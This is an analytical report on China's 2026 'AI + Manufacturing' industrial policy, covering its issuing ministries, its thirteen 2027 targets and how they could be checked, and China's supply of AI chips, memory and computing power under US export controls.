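# China's 2026 "AI + Manufacturing" plan: its tasks, its 2027 targets and progress so far

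## What the plan is, who issued it and where it came from

China's "AI + Manufacturing" plan is a national policy for using artificial intelligence in factories and building up the Chinese companies that supply the technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other central bodies finalised it on 25 December 2025, and MIIT posted it on its website on 7 January 2026. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published a full English translation, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

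By 2027 the eight bodies want China to have a "secure and reliable supply" of key AI technology (a phrase they leave undefined), one of the world's largest AI industries and a leading open-source ecosystem. They also set numerical targets for models, datasets, uses and firms. The headlines of Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026) and Ma's *China sets 2027 goal for breakthrough in core AI tech* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, emphasized the technology over the factories. But more than half of the plan's text is in its two appendices, which cover how industries and individual firms should adopt AI.

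### The eight issuing bodies

MIIT leads the plan. The other seven each control something that MIIT does not.

| Body | What it can do for the plan |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Writes industrial policy, selects model factories for others to copy, and works through an industry department in every province |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates online content and generative AI services open to the public, including the labelling of AI-made material |
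| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Drafts the five-year plans and approves large investment projects |
| Ministry of Education | Steers university courses and the engineering institutes that train people in both AI and manufacturing |
| Ministry of Commerce | Handles foreign trade and investment, and so both exports of industrial AI and the position of foreign-owned firms in China |
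| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) | Supervises the central state-owned firms and can direct them to try out AI and open their plants to suppliers |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Oversees national standards, through the Standardization Administration of China |
| National Data Administration | Coordinates data policy, including industrial datasets and the national computing network |

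The table is based on each body's ordinary duties because the plan does not assign any of its measures to a specific ministry. MIIT has the general lead, but the text does not show which of the eight bodies would be responsible for a missed target.

SASAC probably has the most direct influence over whether firms follow the plan. Central state-owned firms run much of China's steel, oil, power equipment, shipbuilding and aerospace, and the state appoints their leaders. The plan calls for these firms to go first, provide large-scale uses for AI and develop their own agents. MIIT's smart-factory scheme, set out in *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025), shows how such a request is handled. Central state-owned firms certify the "advanced" factories within their own groups, then send the list to MIIT and a copy to SASAC. Managers who ignore the scheme break no law, but SASAC will see from the list that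 their firms have certified few factories.

The Ministry of Finance signed that smart-factory notice but not the AI plan. This is consistent with the plan's funding passage, in which the eight bodies promise to coordinate "existing funding channels" and announce no new budget.

### What "implementation opinions" are

In Chinese law, laws passed by the national legislature rank highest, followed by regulations from the State Council (China's cabinet) and then rules from ministries. Below these are a very large number of what officials call regulatory documents, which agencies publish without following the rule-making procedure. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley explains in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* that these documents are considered generally binding even though they are not legislation. Under a 2018 State Council circular, an agency without a basis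 in law cannot use one to create a penalty, a licence or a compulsory measure, or to add to the obligations of citizens and firms. A firm that challenges an official decision in court can also ask the judges to review the document it was based on.

An "opinion" (意见) is a standard type of official document. The Communist Party's 1996 rules on its documents, *中国共产党机关公文处理条例*, define it as a document that gives views on an important problem and ways of handling it. The plan is close to advice for private manufacturers, because the parts that concern firms use the verbs "encourage", "support" and "guide", but it is an instruction to officials. The general regulation on government documents describes such texts as tools for carrying out policy and for guiding and assigning work. It is reproduced in *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, from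 the US Congress's commission on China (CECC).

In practice the instruction moves down the hierarchy, and the money tends to appear further down. When Shanghai's industry commission issued *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026) in July 2026, it gave the national plan as its reason and offered up to 20 million yuan for work on core technologies such as industrial models and agents. The national text points to several other sources of money:

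- The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund is to build up a reserve of projects and draw in outside capital.
- Local governments may give firms "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of buying computing power and AI services.
- Existing policies that support the first buyers of new Chinese equipment, materials and software are to cover AI products too.

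The plan sets no penalties for provinces or firms that fall short. Some other policy opinions carry more force. The Green Finance & Development Center's *Interpretation of the Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee* (2026) describes opinions on saving energy that the Party and State Council leadership issued together with formal assessment measures, which lay out who in government is responsible for what. No such measures accompany the AI plan. It includes promises to estimate the size of the AI industry and to build indicators for monitoring how firms use AI, but not the indicators themselves.

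The plan does not order foreign firms to localize or to tie their data governance to Chinese standards, and one of its measures encourages them to develop generative AI in China. SESEC, an office that represents European standards bodies in China, therefore reads the policy too strongly in *MIIT Releases Implementation Opinion on “AI + Manufacturing”*, which warns that it demands "deep structural localization" from European companies and "mandates" mechanisms that tie data governance to Chinese standards. Technical standards could still create some of this pressure. The plan names five standards groups to write the technical rules for industrial AI, and a foreign supplier whose product does not fit those rules may struggle to sell it. SESEC's advice to take part in the drafting makes sense on either reading.

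### How the text is built

The main text has nine parts. The first sets out the goals. The next seven contain 21 numbered measures: three on computing power, models and data; five on spreading AI through industries, firms and regions; three on new products, from machine tools to agents; three on the companies and research centres that are to do the work; three on standards, open source and training; two on security; and two on international cooperation. The last part, on coordination and money, has none.

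Appendix 1 covers five industry groups: raw materials, equipment manufacturing, consumer goods, electronics, and software and IT services. For the first three groups, it describes the intended uses of AI in each of 16 industries, including steel, cars, shipbuilding, textiles and pharmaceuticals. For electronics and software, it instead lists eight tasks, such as designing components or building datasets for programmers. CSET's editors note that few national AI policies in China go into this much detail about how particular industries should use large models. Appendix 2 is a guide for individual companies, with 29 articles that run from assessing a company's readiness to securing the finished system.

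Two versions of the plan are in circulation, so quotations from it can differ. CSET translated the text on MIIT's website. A Chinese text that also circulated on 7 January, *“人工智能+制造”专项行动实施意见* (2026), has the same nine parts and 21 measures but different wording in places, and is probably an earlier draft. Many of the differences concern agents, meaning AI software that carries out a task in several steps. The measure on machine tools and robots covers AI in general in the circulated text, but agents built into the machines in MIIT's text. MIIT's text also includes support for agent app stores and a target number of industrial agents, which the other text lacks. If the circulated text is the earlier one, the drafters gave agents more prominence late in the process.

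### The policies behind it

The plan continues a line of industrial policy that began with Made in China 2025, the State Council's 2015 strategy to move Chinese industry into more advanced products. Foreign business groups objected strongly to that strategy. In 2017, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, the US Chamber of Commerce called it a "decisive shift" from market reform towards state-directed outcomes. Chinese officials largely stopped using the name in public from 2018, but they kept the thinking and some of the phrasing. CSET's translators found that Appendix 1 of the new plan opens with lines taken directly from the start of Made in China 2025.

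A 2021 smart manufacturing plan, *“十四五”智能制造发展规划*, covered the five years to 2025. It focused mainly on an earlier stage of modernisation, getting machines to produce digital records and connecting them to one another. MIIT and its partners wanted 70% of above-scale manufacturers (those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan) to have basically reached that stage by 2025, and they wanted at least 500 demonstration factories by then. By 2035, all above-scale manufacturers were to be digital and connected, and the leading firms in key industries were to be "basically" intelligent. The 2021 plan includes AI in a list of technologies alongside 5G, big data and edge computing (processing data close to the machine).

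In 2021, officials reported that pilot projects had raised production efficiency by 45% on average and cut both product development times and defect rates by 35%. Officials had chosen these projects as showpieces, so the figures are weak evidence of what an ordinary factory could expect.

Policy documents then began to name AI in their titles. In *关于组织开展人工智能赋能新型工业化典型应用案例征集工作的通知* (2024), MIIT asked provinces, central state-owned firms and industry associations for examples of AI in use in ten industries. The State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions on 26 August 2025, according to China Briefing's *Understanding China’s AI + Manufacturing Roadmap*. The opinions call for AI across the whole economy and in public services. The manufacturing plan applies that wider policy to factories, and its opening paragraph gives carrying out the opinions as its purpose. Some local governments acted before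 the national plan came out. Chongqing's industry commission adopted its own version, *重庆市促进实数融合推动“人工智能+制造”实施方案* (2025), a week earlier, on 30 December 2025, and cited the State Council directly.

In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations called for "AI Plus" to go ahead in full. The government did not publish the finished five-year plan until March 2026, so MIIT and its partners were working from the recommendations when they wrote the "AI + Manufacturing" plan.

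In the same week of January 2026, MIIT released an overlapping plan for the industrial internet, the networks and software platforms that let machines, production lines and companies exchange data. Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026) gives the main goals for 2028: new industrial networks at no fewer than 50,000 enterprises, and high-quality datasets in 20 key industries. An MIIT bureau argues in *深化AI与工业互联网融合应用 一体推进新型工业化* (2026) that AI in a factory needs a network that carries a lot of data with little delay and few interruptions, which the industrial internet can provide. It adds that AI makes the platforms more useful, for instance through a shared "model pool" that firms can use.

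The industrial internet plan supplies much of the infrastructure for the AI plan. The two plans have different end dates, but both call for datasets, industry models and agents. A steel industry dataset could count towards either plan or both, so readers need to check which plan an official progress figure refers to.

### Supplying the technology and using it

The "AI + Manufacturing" plan sums up its approach in two phrases. "Industrialization of intelligence" (智能产业化) means turning AI into an industry that sells chips, models and software. "Intelligentization of industries" (产业智能化) means using those products in existing industries. Each is meant to support the other, which the plan calls "two-way empowerment".

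The argument is that AI companies and manufacturers need each other. An AI company can build a capable model but has no experience of running a rolling mill, and the records it would need to learn from belong to the steelmaker, which usually has nobody who can train a model. A sale combines the AI company's skills with the steelmaker's records, and what the AI company learns improves the product it offers the next customer. Zhang Li, who heads the China Electronics and Information Industry Development Institute, a research body under MIIT, adds in a commentary on the plan that AI is itself a part of manufacturing, since somebody has to make the chips and the robots. He admits that chips, basic software and core algorithms are still weak points for China.

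The two aims can also conflict. A factory manager who cares only about output would choose the model and chip that worked best, wherever they came from, while the government wants the same purchase to support domestic suppliers. In Appendix 2, the government asks firms to consider a model's origin as well as its performance, which allows them to favor domestic suppliers, but it doesn't rule out any country.

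A cement works, one of the kinds of plant named in Appendix 1, illustrates the plan's basic terms. Cement makers heat limestone and clay in a rotating kiln to about 1,450°C to form hard lumps called clinker, which they then grind into powder. The standard test of cement strength takes 28 days, so by the time a bad result comes back, the kiln has produced another four weeks of clinker. A forecast on the day of production would be very useful, and the appendix lists "cement clinker strength prediction" as one use of AI.

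To get the forecast, the works first needs a **dataset**. The works already stores kiln temperatures, fuel rates and the chemistry of the raw materials, probably in several systems whose timestamps don't match. Staff have to remove readings from broken sensors, align the timestamps and label each batch with the strength the laboratory measured a month later, so that the model has the right answer to learn from. Once someone has checked the result, the works has what the plan calls a high-quality dataset.

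An **industry model** is a model that developers have trained or adapted for one industry, here building materials. It learns from many production records how kiln conditions relate to the product's strength. The drafters want a large model for the whole sector and small models for single steps, such as running the kiln. A **general-purpose model**, such as those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, has learned from a broad range of text and other data. It can explain a maintenance manual or draft a shift report without special training, but it has no information about a particular kiln until someone connects it to the plant's data or trains it further.

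A model only produces an answer, and an **agent** takes over some of the work of acting on it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another research institute under MIIT, defines an agent in *工业智能创新发展报告* (2026) as a system that combines sensing, deciding and acting. In the cement works, an agent might detect that the forecast strength is falling, work out a change to the raw mix, send the new setting to the control system and then check whether the forecast recovers. A cautious plant would have the agent ask an operator before sending the new setting.

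All of this needs **compute**, the processing power of specialised chips. Training a model takes a lot of compute for a limited time, usually in a data centre. Running the finished model takes much less for each answer but continues every day. Appendix 2 recommends training models in the cloud and running slimmed-down versions on computers near the machines, so that a slow connection cannot delay a decision about the kiln.

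Officials would call the strength forecast an **application scenario**, meaning one defined use of AI in a business. If the forecast works well, they may name the company a **benchmark enterprise**, an official example for other cement makers to copy.

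## The 2027 targets and how each can be checked

The eight bodies set thirteen goals for 2027, including naming benchmark enterprises, in a single paragraph near the start of the plan. Six of the goals have a number. The plan does not name a body to do the counting, so the second column of the table gives the most likely one. The wording of the goals follows CSET's translation.

| Goal for 2027 | Countable, and by whom? | What the drafters left undefined | Evidence an outsider could use |
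|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and reliable supply of key AI technology | No | Which technologies, and secure against what | Share of Chinese chips in new data centres; whether work continues when foreign supply stops |
| Industry scale and "enabling capabilities" among the world's highest | Scale, through MIIT's estimates; capabilities, no | What belongs to the AI industry; how many countries count as "among the highest" | Revenue in several countries, on one definition |
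| 3 to 5 general-purpose models deeply applied in manufacturing | The models, by MIIT; the depth, no | How many factories, for which tasks | Named customers; paid use by manufacturers |
| Industry models for every sector | Only against a list of sectors | What a sector is; whether the model must be in use | A model for each industry in Appendix 1, with users beyond its developer |
| 1,000 high-level industrial agents | Yes, MIIT | "High-level"; whether copies count | A public list with developer, plant and task |
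| 100 high-quality industrial datasets | Yes, MIIT or the National Data Administration | Size, quality threshold, who may use them | A catalogue with access terms; models trained on the data |
| 500 typical application scenarios popularized | Yes, MIIT | How many firms must adopt each one | Number of plants that copied each use |
| 2 to 3 "ecosystem-dominating" firms with global influence | Yes, once MIIT names them | Dominance and influence | Foreign customers; outside developers who build on their products |
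| A group of specialised small and medium-sized firms | No number | Size of the group | Official lists of "little giant" firms |
| A group of service providers that "understand AI and know industry" | No number | Size of the group; qualifications | Industry directories; repeat customers |
| 1,000 benchmark enterprises | Yes, MIIT and the provinces | Selection criteria | Published lists; results before and after |
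| A globally leading open-source ecosystem | Only in parts | Leading in what | Downloads, adapted versions, foreign contributors |
| Better safety and security governance | No | The starting point | Published standards; incident reports |

The paragraph ends with a promise to "contribute Chinese solutions" to the development of AI, which is too loose to test at all.

Officials can meet some of these goals by their own decision. The Chinese verb for the benchmark enterprises is 选树, roughly "select and hold up as a model", so the ministries can meet that target by choosing 1,000 enterprises. The goal for general-purpose models is to "promote" (推动) their deep application, and officials could say they had done so even if few factories adopted the models. The targets for agents and datasets are firmer because someone has to build them.

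### "Among the highest" and "globally leading"

English translations often make the goal for the AI industry's size and capability stronger than it is in Chinese. The original phrase, 稳居世界前列, means to hold a place securely (稳居) in the world's front row (前列). A front row has room for several countries, and holding a place implies that China is already there. CSET's "firmly ranking among the highest in the world" is close, as is "remaining among the world's forefront" in Xinhua's English report. SESEC's "maintain global leadership" is stronger than the Chinese. In the list of goals, the drafters use "globally leading" (全球领先) only for the open-source ecosystem.

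This goal would be hard for China to fail, since it would have to drop out of the leading group of countries and nobody has defined how many countries that group includes. In October 2026, MIIT put China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan and over 6,600 companies, according to China Central Television (CCTV) in *工信部：推动“人工智能+制造”赋能新型工业化* (2026). Turning those figures into a world ranking would require applying the same definition of "core" to other countries.

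The word 安全 causes a different problem because, as CSET's editors note, it covers both protection from accidents and protection from deliberate harm. "Secure supply" is the more natural reading here, because the measures on technology concern Chinese chips and operating systems. SESEC's "safe, secure and trustworthy supply" could also mean that the technology itself should behave safely, which would require a different test.

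### The target missing from the first reports

People who learned of the plan from the press in January 2026 mostly saw only five of its six numerical targets. The copy that circulated on 7 January omits the sixth, 1,000 agents, but otherwise has the same goals as MIIT's text. Xinhua's first Chinese report, Zhou Yuan's *到2027年中国人工智能关键核心技术实现安全可靠供给* (2026), also leaves out the agents, as does its English report. The China Daily website's *每日一词 | “人工智能+制造”* (2026), a vocabulary lesson from 9 January, omits them too, and its English introduction confuses the plan with the separate one for the industrial internet.

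Zhou was probably working from the circulated copy, because the report's phrase about AI for machine tools and robots matches that copy word for word, not MIIT's text. SESEC and China Policy's *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'* both list the target of 1,000 agents, and Xinhua was quoting it by September in *“十五五”开局之年智能工厂发展观察* (2026).

The main texts also differ in about half of the 21 measures. Besides the changes on agents in machinery and app stores, these are the main ones:

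| Subject | Circulated copy | MIIT's text |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A platform to interconnect computing centres, plus a national monitoring platform | Only the national monitoring platform |
| Evaluation | Model rankings, plus a "comprehensive" system for evaluating AI products and their uses | Model rankings only |
| Assessing firms | Readiness to use AI | Maturity in intelligent manufacturing |
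| Rolling out agents | "Orderly" | "Accelerate" |
| Regions | A role for national AI pilot zones | No mention of them; adds economic and technological development zones |
| Open source | Development kits and other tools | Licences written for AI projects |
| Training | National AI colleges | Three named institutes, in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen |
| Foreign business | Helping strong Chinese industries expand abroad | "Industrial cooperation", including foreign investment in AI |

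The change to evaluation matters most for checking the plan. A ranking compares how well models answer a set of test questions, so it can't show whether a steelworks that bought one now makes better steel. The wider evaluation system in the circulated copy might have covered that.

### How one target can look both met and missed

In November 2026, MIIT and five other bodies announced 34 factories for the top tier of their smart-factory scheme. These factories had developed more than 1,000 industrial agents, according to Shanghai Securities News in *智能制造“进阶”* (2026). A week later, CCTV reported in *我国加速推进“人工智能+制造”专项行动* (2026) that the country had selected and promoted just over 100 agents. The first figure would mean that 34 factories alone had met the national target of 1,000 a year early, and the second that the country was about a tenth of the way there.

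Both figures can be right, because the first includes whatever a factory calls an agent and the second includes only those officials have selected. A definition of "agent" would only partly help. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) defines an agent as a system that senses, decides and acts, but a plant could still describe the same software as one large agent or a dozen small ones. MIIT seems to favour the stricter count. At a press conference in October, reported in CCTV's *加快发展新一代智能制造 工信部明确四方面重点举措* (2026), officials promised to promote agents one at a time, as each matures.

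The dataset target has the same problem. Jiangsu Province alone aims for around 100 high-quality industry datasets by 2027, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for “Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing”* (2026). That equals the target for the whole country. Either the national standard for a high-quality dataset will be much higher than Jiangsu's, or the national target is very easy to meet.

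The plan aims to *popularize* 500 application scenarios by 2027. In October 2026 MIIT released a catalogue of more than 1,000 "high-value" scenarios in 20 fields, but CAICT's vice-president, Wei Liang, told CCTV that these fall into three grades. Scenarios in the top grade work reliably, and other firms can copy them. Those in the middle grade have finished a pilot and need wider use, and those in the lowest still have technical problems to solve. Wei added that nearly half of AI scenarios have stalled at the pilot stage. Because the target is to popularize scenarios, it should be compared with the number in the top grade, and ideally with the number of plants that have copied each one.

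### Counting activity and measuring results

None of the thirteen goals concerns what factories gain from using AI. China could reach 1,000 agents and 1,000 benchmark enterprises without any change in output per worker, product quality or cost. Officials can influence the number of datasets much more directly than defect rates, which also depend on materials, staff and orders. That is a reason to set targets for counts, though the counts are only worth having if they lead to better results in factories.

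Appendix 2 of the plan lists measures of results for firms to use when choosing a model. For production, these are the share of products that pass inspection, missed defects and false alarms. Firms need to track both missed defects and false alarms, because a camera system that rejects every weld misses no defects but is useless. For maintenance, the appendix suggests measuring the accuracy of fault predictions and the fall in maintenance costs, and for design, how many of the AI's proposals engineers adopt. A national sample of these figures, from before and after firms introduced AI, would be a much better test than any number in the list of goals, but the plan does not ask firms to report them.

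In June 2026, MIIT credited its smart-factory scheme with cutting defect rates by 47% and product development times by 38% on average, as National Business Daily reported in *我国已构建四级智能工厂体系 实现规模化建设智能工厂* (2026). A 47% cut could take a plant from 2% defective products to about 1.1%, or from 0.2% to about 0.11%, and the first improvement is worth far more. The report gives no starting levels and no comparison with factories outside the scheme, some of which will also have improved. The figures also cover smart factories in general, so much of the gain may have come from ordinary automation rather than AI.

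Adoption rates are somewhere between the two kinds of measure. According to MIIT, more than 30% of above-scale manufacturers used AI at the end of June 2026. A rate is harder to inflate than a count because it has a denominator, but this one depends on how use is defined. A chatbot in the sales office is a much smaller change than a model that controls a furnace. The national plan sets no target rates, but Chongqing's plan sets some for older technology. By 2027, 90% of the city's above-scale firms are to use digital design tools and 75% of key production steps are to be under numerical control.

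### How officials judged the 2021 targets

The 2021 smart manufacturing plan was more specific. Besides 70% of above-scale manufacturers basically digital and connected and at least 500 demonstration factories, its authors set these targets for 2025:

- "Market satisfaction rates" above 70% for smart manufacturing equipment and above 50% for industrial software. The rate for equipment was already over 50% in 2021.
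- At least 150 capable suppliers of complete smart-manufacturing systems. The 2021 figure was just over 40, but it covered only suppliers with more than 1 billion yuan in revenue, so the two numbers do not measure the same thing.
- At least 200 new or revised standards.
- At least 120 influential industrial internet platforms, up from almost 80.

The 2021 plan's market satisfaction rate is the closest precedent for "secure and reliable supply". The plan does not define the rate, but it lists the measures for reaching it under the heading of strengthening China's own supply. China Policy's *70 percent self-sufficiency* treats it as the share of demand that Chinese suppliers meet, which is probably right. The 2026 plan sets no such percentage, so its most prominent goal is harder to check than the 2021 target.

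On 26 August 2026, almost eight months after the 14th Five-Year Plan period ended, MIIT officials announced that they had successfully completed all of the plan's goals and tasks, Yicai reported in *工信部：我国产业“向新、向优、向智、向绿”升级步伐明显加快* (2026). The statement included no separate figures for the smart manufacturing targets.

One of the measures also changed. In 2024 the ministries started a four-tier smart-factory scheme, and official progress reports now use its tiers in place of "demonstration factories". CAICT's *智能工厂发展报告* (2026) counted more than 500 factories in the second-highest tier in January 2026, but this figure isn't comparable with the old target of 500 because the criteria are different. The basic tier has the largest figure in these reports, which grew from 35,000 factories in June 2026 to more than 60,000 in November. It is also the weakest figure, because MIIT's 2025 notice lets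 firms assess themselves for that tier.

A stricter assessment is possible. *中国制造业十大重点领域突破发展成效评估* (Wang Liheng, You Zheng, Yan Jianlin and colleagues, 2026) grades 16 industries from the ten priority areas of Made in China 2025 on market influence, technical competitiveness and how securely China controls the technology. It found that five had beaten their goals and led the world, two had fully met them, eight had "basically" met them but still trailed the best foreign competitors, and one had failed. These are Chinese experts grading a Chinese strategy, and "basically" is generous for industries that are still behind. But they graded each industry by name and were willing to fail one. The same method would work for "secure and reliable supply", with separate grades for training chips, chips for running models, operating systems and so on.

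### The deadline and the monitoring

The Chinese phrase 到2027年 almost certainly means by the end of 2027, although the English "by 2027" could also mean before the year begins. The 2021 plan used the same phrase for 2025, the last year of its five-year period. In early December 2026, the ministries have therefore used about eleven months and have nearly thirteen left, so it is too early to count any unmet target as missed.

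Under the last part of the plan, officials are to estimate the industry's size, build indicators of how firms use AI, improve a platform for analysing the industry, and follow trends abroad. Only the indicators would show what is happening inside factories. The plan sets no date for the indicators and does not require anyone to publish the results or have outsiders check them. The plan's regular rankings of AI models and directories of good service providers should leave a public record.

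The 2027 deadline also falls in the middle of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, so no end-of-period review will be due then to prompt MIIT to report whether the targets were met. If MIIT takes as long as it did last time, it will report around August 2028. It could also assess the targets as part of its review of the whole five years, which would not come before 2031.

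## Securing chips and computing power

A secure and reliable supply of key AI technology is the one of the plan's thirteen goals for 2027 that depends most on chips. MLex's *China targets self-reliant AI technologies by 2027 under manufacturing push* (2026) interprets this goal as a push to cut reliance on foreign technology, and the first of the plan's 21 measures is consistent with that. In it, the ministries promise to support "breakthroughs" in chips for training AI models, chips for running them inside devices, AI servers, fast links between machines and operating systems for cloud data centres. They don't mention domestic suppliers, but the word "breakthroughs" suggests they mean Chinese technology, since Chinese companies would have little need for breakthroughs if they could buy whatever they wanted from Nvidia, the American firm that leads the world market for AI chips.

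### What measure 1 covers

Suppose a car maker wants cameras that can spot bad welds. Engineers first train a model on thousands of weld photographs in a data centre. The data centre's **training chips**, a type of AI accelerator, do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. An **AI server** typically holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. A large model needs many servers, so **high-speed interconnects** carry intermediate results between chips and between servers. The **cloud operating system** divides the computing power among customers, starts their jobs and moves work off broken machines.

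Once the model is ready, the car maker installs it in the plant, where an **on-device inference chip** in or beside the camera runs it on each new weld. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) Measure 1 also promotes other equipment a factory might use, such as small servers near the production line and "all-in-one machines", which CSET's editors describe as hardware sold with a Chinese model already installed.

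The **national compute network** is meant to make better use of this computing power. The ministries want a national platform that monitors computing centres and schedules work across them, so that a factory in a crowded coastal province could use idle chips inland. The circulated copy of the plan also included a platform for connecting the centres, which MIIT's text leaves out. The idea returned in October 2026, when vice-minister Yu Xiaohui promised "compute interconnection nodes" and more efficient use of public computing power, according to CCTV.

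### Why training is harder to supply than inference

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. A model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training it by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,600 gigabytes, because the chips must also store how to adjust each parameter and a running record of earlier adjustments. No single chip holds that much, so engineers spread the model over many chips.

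Those chips then have to synchronise their work. Each group processes its share of the examples, the groups exchange results, and all of them update the model before the next round begins. One slow chip or faulty cable holds up the rest, and a breakdown can force the whole job to restart from the last saved copy. Failures disrupt inference less because a data centre can send different requests to different servers. If one server fails, only the requests it was handling are affected.

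Developers can also shrink a finished model by storing each parameter in one byte or even half a byte, which suits cheaper chips. They can do this during training too, but it takes more care because rounding errors can build up over many thousands of training steps.

The model for a weld camera may be small enough to run on a chip from an older production line. Chinese chips for large language models also need fast memory, even if they are used only for inference. A model that uses all its parameters for every word must read all of them from memory each time. If the model takes up 100 gigabytes and the hardware reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, a single user can get at most 40 words a second, however fast the processor is.

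### How much of the market Chinese chips hold

TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the market research firm IDC for accelerators in Chinese data centres. Nvidia's and Huawei's unit numbers imply a total of about 2 million chips in the first half of 2026. The other unit numbers in the table are estimates based on that total.

| Supplier | Share of units, first half of 2026 | Units |
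|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| All others, Chinese and foreign | 19% | about 380,000 |

The five named Chinese suppliers had a combined share of 47%. IDC tracks six more, so the full Chinese share was between 47% and 66%. That range is consistent with the headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

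Much of the change came from Nvidia, which shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, a 44% drop. Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more, making up about half of the loss, and smaller suppliers had to cover the rest. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that one of them, Biren, took in $183.9 million in the half-year. That was growth of almost 2,000%, which implies revenue of only about $9 million a year earlier.

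According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said in September that the company's Ascend AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. But IDC put Nvidia about 106,000 chips ahead in the first half of the year. Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia during the summer, or Xu may have been comparing something other than units.

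Unit counts also don't reflect how much the chips differ in performance. Hart estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% to 70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, when running language models. In four-bit arithmetic, Hart estimates that it delivers about one-seventh of the performance of Nvidia's newer B300. These estimates call for some caution because Hart also projects that Huawei will have a 60% market share by the end of 2026, more than double IDC's figure for the first half. But even a large correction would leave the 910C far behind the B300.

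### What goes into a Chinese chip

A chip with a Chinese brand can still depend on foreign companies at several steps.

China is strongest at the design step, as the number of suppliers in the table suggests. But Chinese engineers have long relied on software from Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany to check circuits before they are manufactured. Appendix 1 of the plan calls for connecting such software to AI models and other company systems to shorten development. That would make engineers faster, but they would still depend on the foreign tools.

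Fabrication is much harder. TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's chips, but US rules stop it from making equally powerful AI chips for Chinese firms. Huawei therefore uses SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which makes the 910C on a 7-nanometre process, several generations behind TSMC's best. The finest processes use extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC instead prints its finest layers in several passes on older machines, and each pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. If 40 chips in every 100 work instead of 80, the factory needs twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips.

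In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, made it harder for Chinese firms to have advanced chips made by manufacturers other than SMIC. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless someone shows otherwise. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, manufacturers and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Some of those ways depend on where the chip designer's parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm would probably gain little by ordering chips through a foreign subsidiary.

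High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be just as serious a bottleneck. Its makers stack layers of memory and place the stack right beside the processor to shorten the distance data travels. Stacking is difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers comes out right 95% of the time, only about 66% of the stacks work. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States have made nearly all of the world's supply, and HBM has its own entry on the US list of controlled goods. CXMT, China's main producer of working memory, is further along with ordinary memory than with HBM. TechNode's October headlines include CXMT's plans for new DDR5, the standard memory in servers. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design, but it still needs a factory that can produce that memory in volume.

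Packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections. China has large packaging companies, but a mistake at this stage wastes a processor and several memory stacks, which are all scarce. The next step, mounting the packages on circuit boards, is less of a worry. Investment in circuit boards reached about 169.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and China Daily's *Policy to spur next-gen smart plants* (2026) attributes the rise to AI servers and data centres.

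Huawei is well suited to developing interconnects because it built its business on telecoms equipment. In the press release that ServerNews links to, the company promotes an architecture that it says can make a million processors work as one computer. Designing for up to a million chips is far from running that many in one system, and Huawei shipped only 572,000 in half a year.

The least visible dependence is on software. Developers have written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, since 2007, and moving a program to Huawei's Ascend chips can mean rewriting and retesting parts of it. Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If that was still a goal in September 2026, some models presumably still needed extra work. The plan promotes policies to support the first buyers of new products,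 but its Appendix 2 advises firms to check that models and software tools work together and to prefer mature products already proven in industry. A cautious engineer could take that advice as a reason to stay with Nvidia.

### American limits on sales and Chinese limits on purchases

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, it relaxed the rules for the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, and began reviewing applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that the chips had to pass through the United States, where importers paid a 25% tariff, and that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

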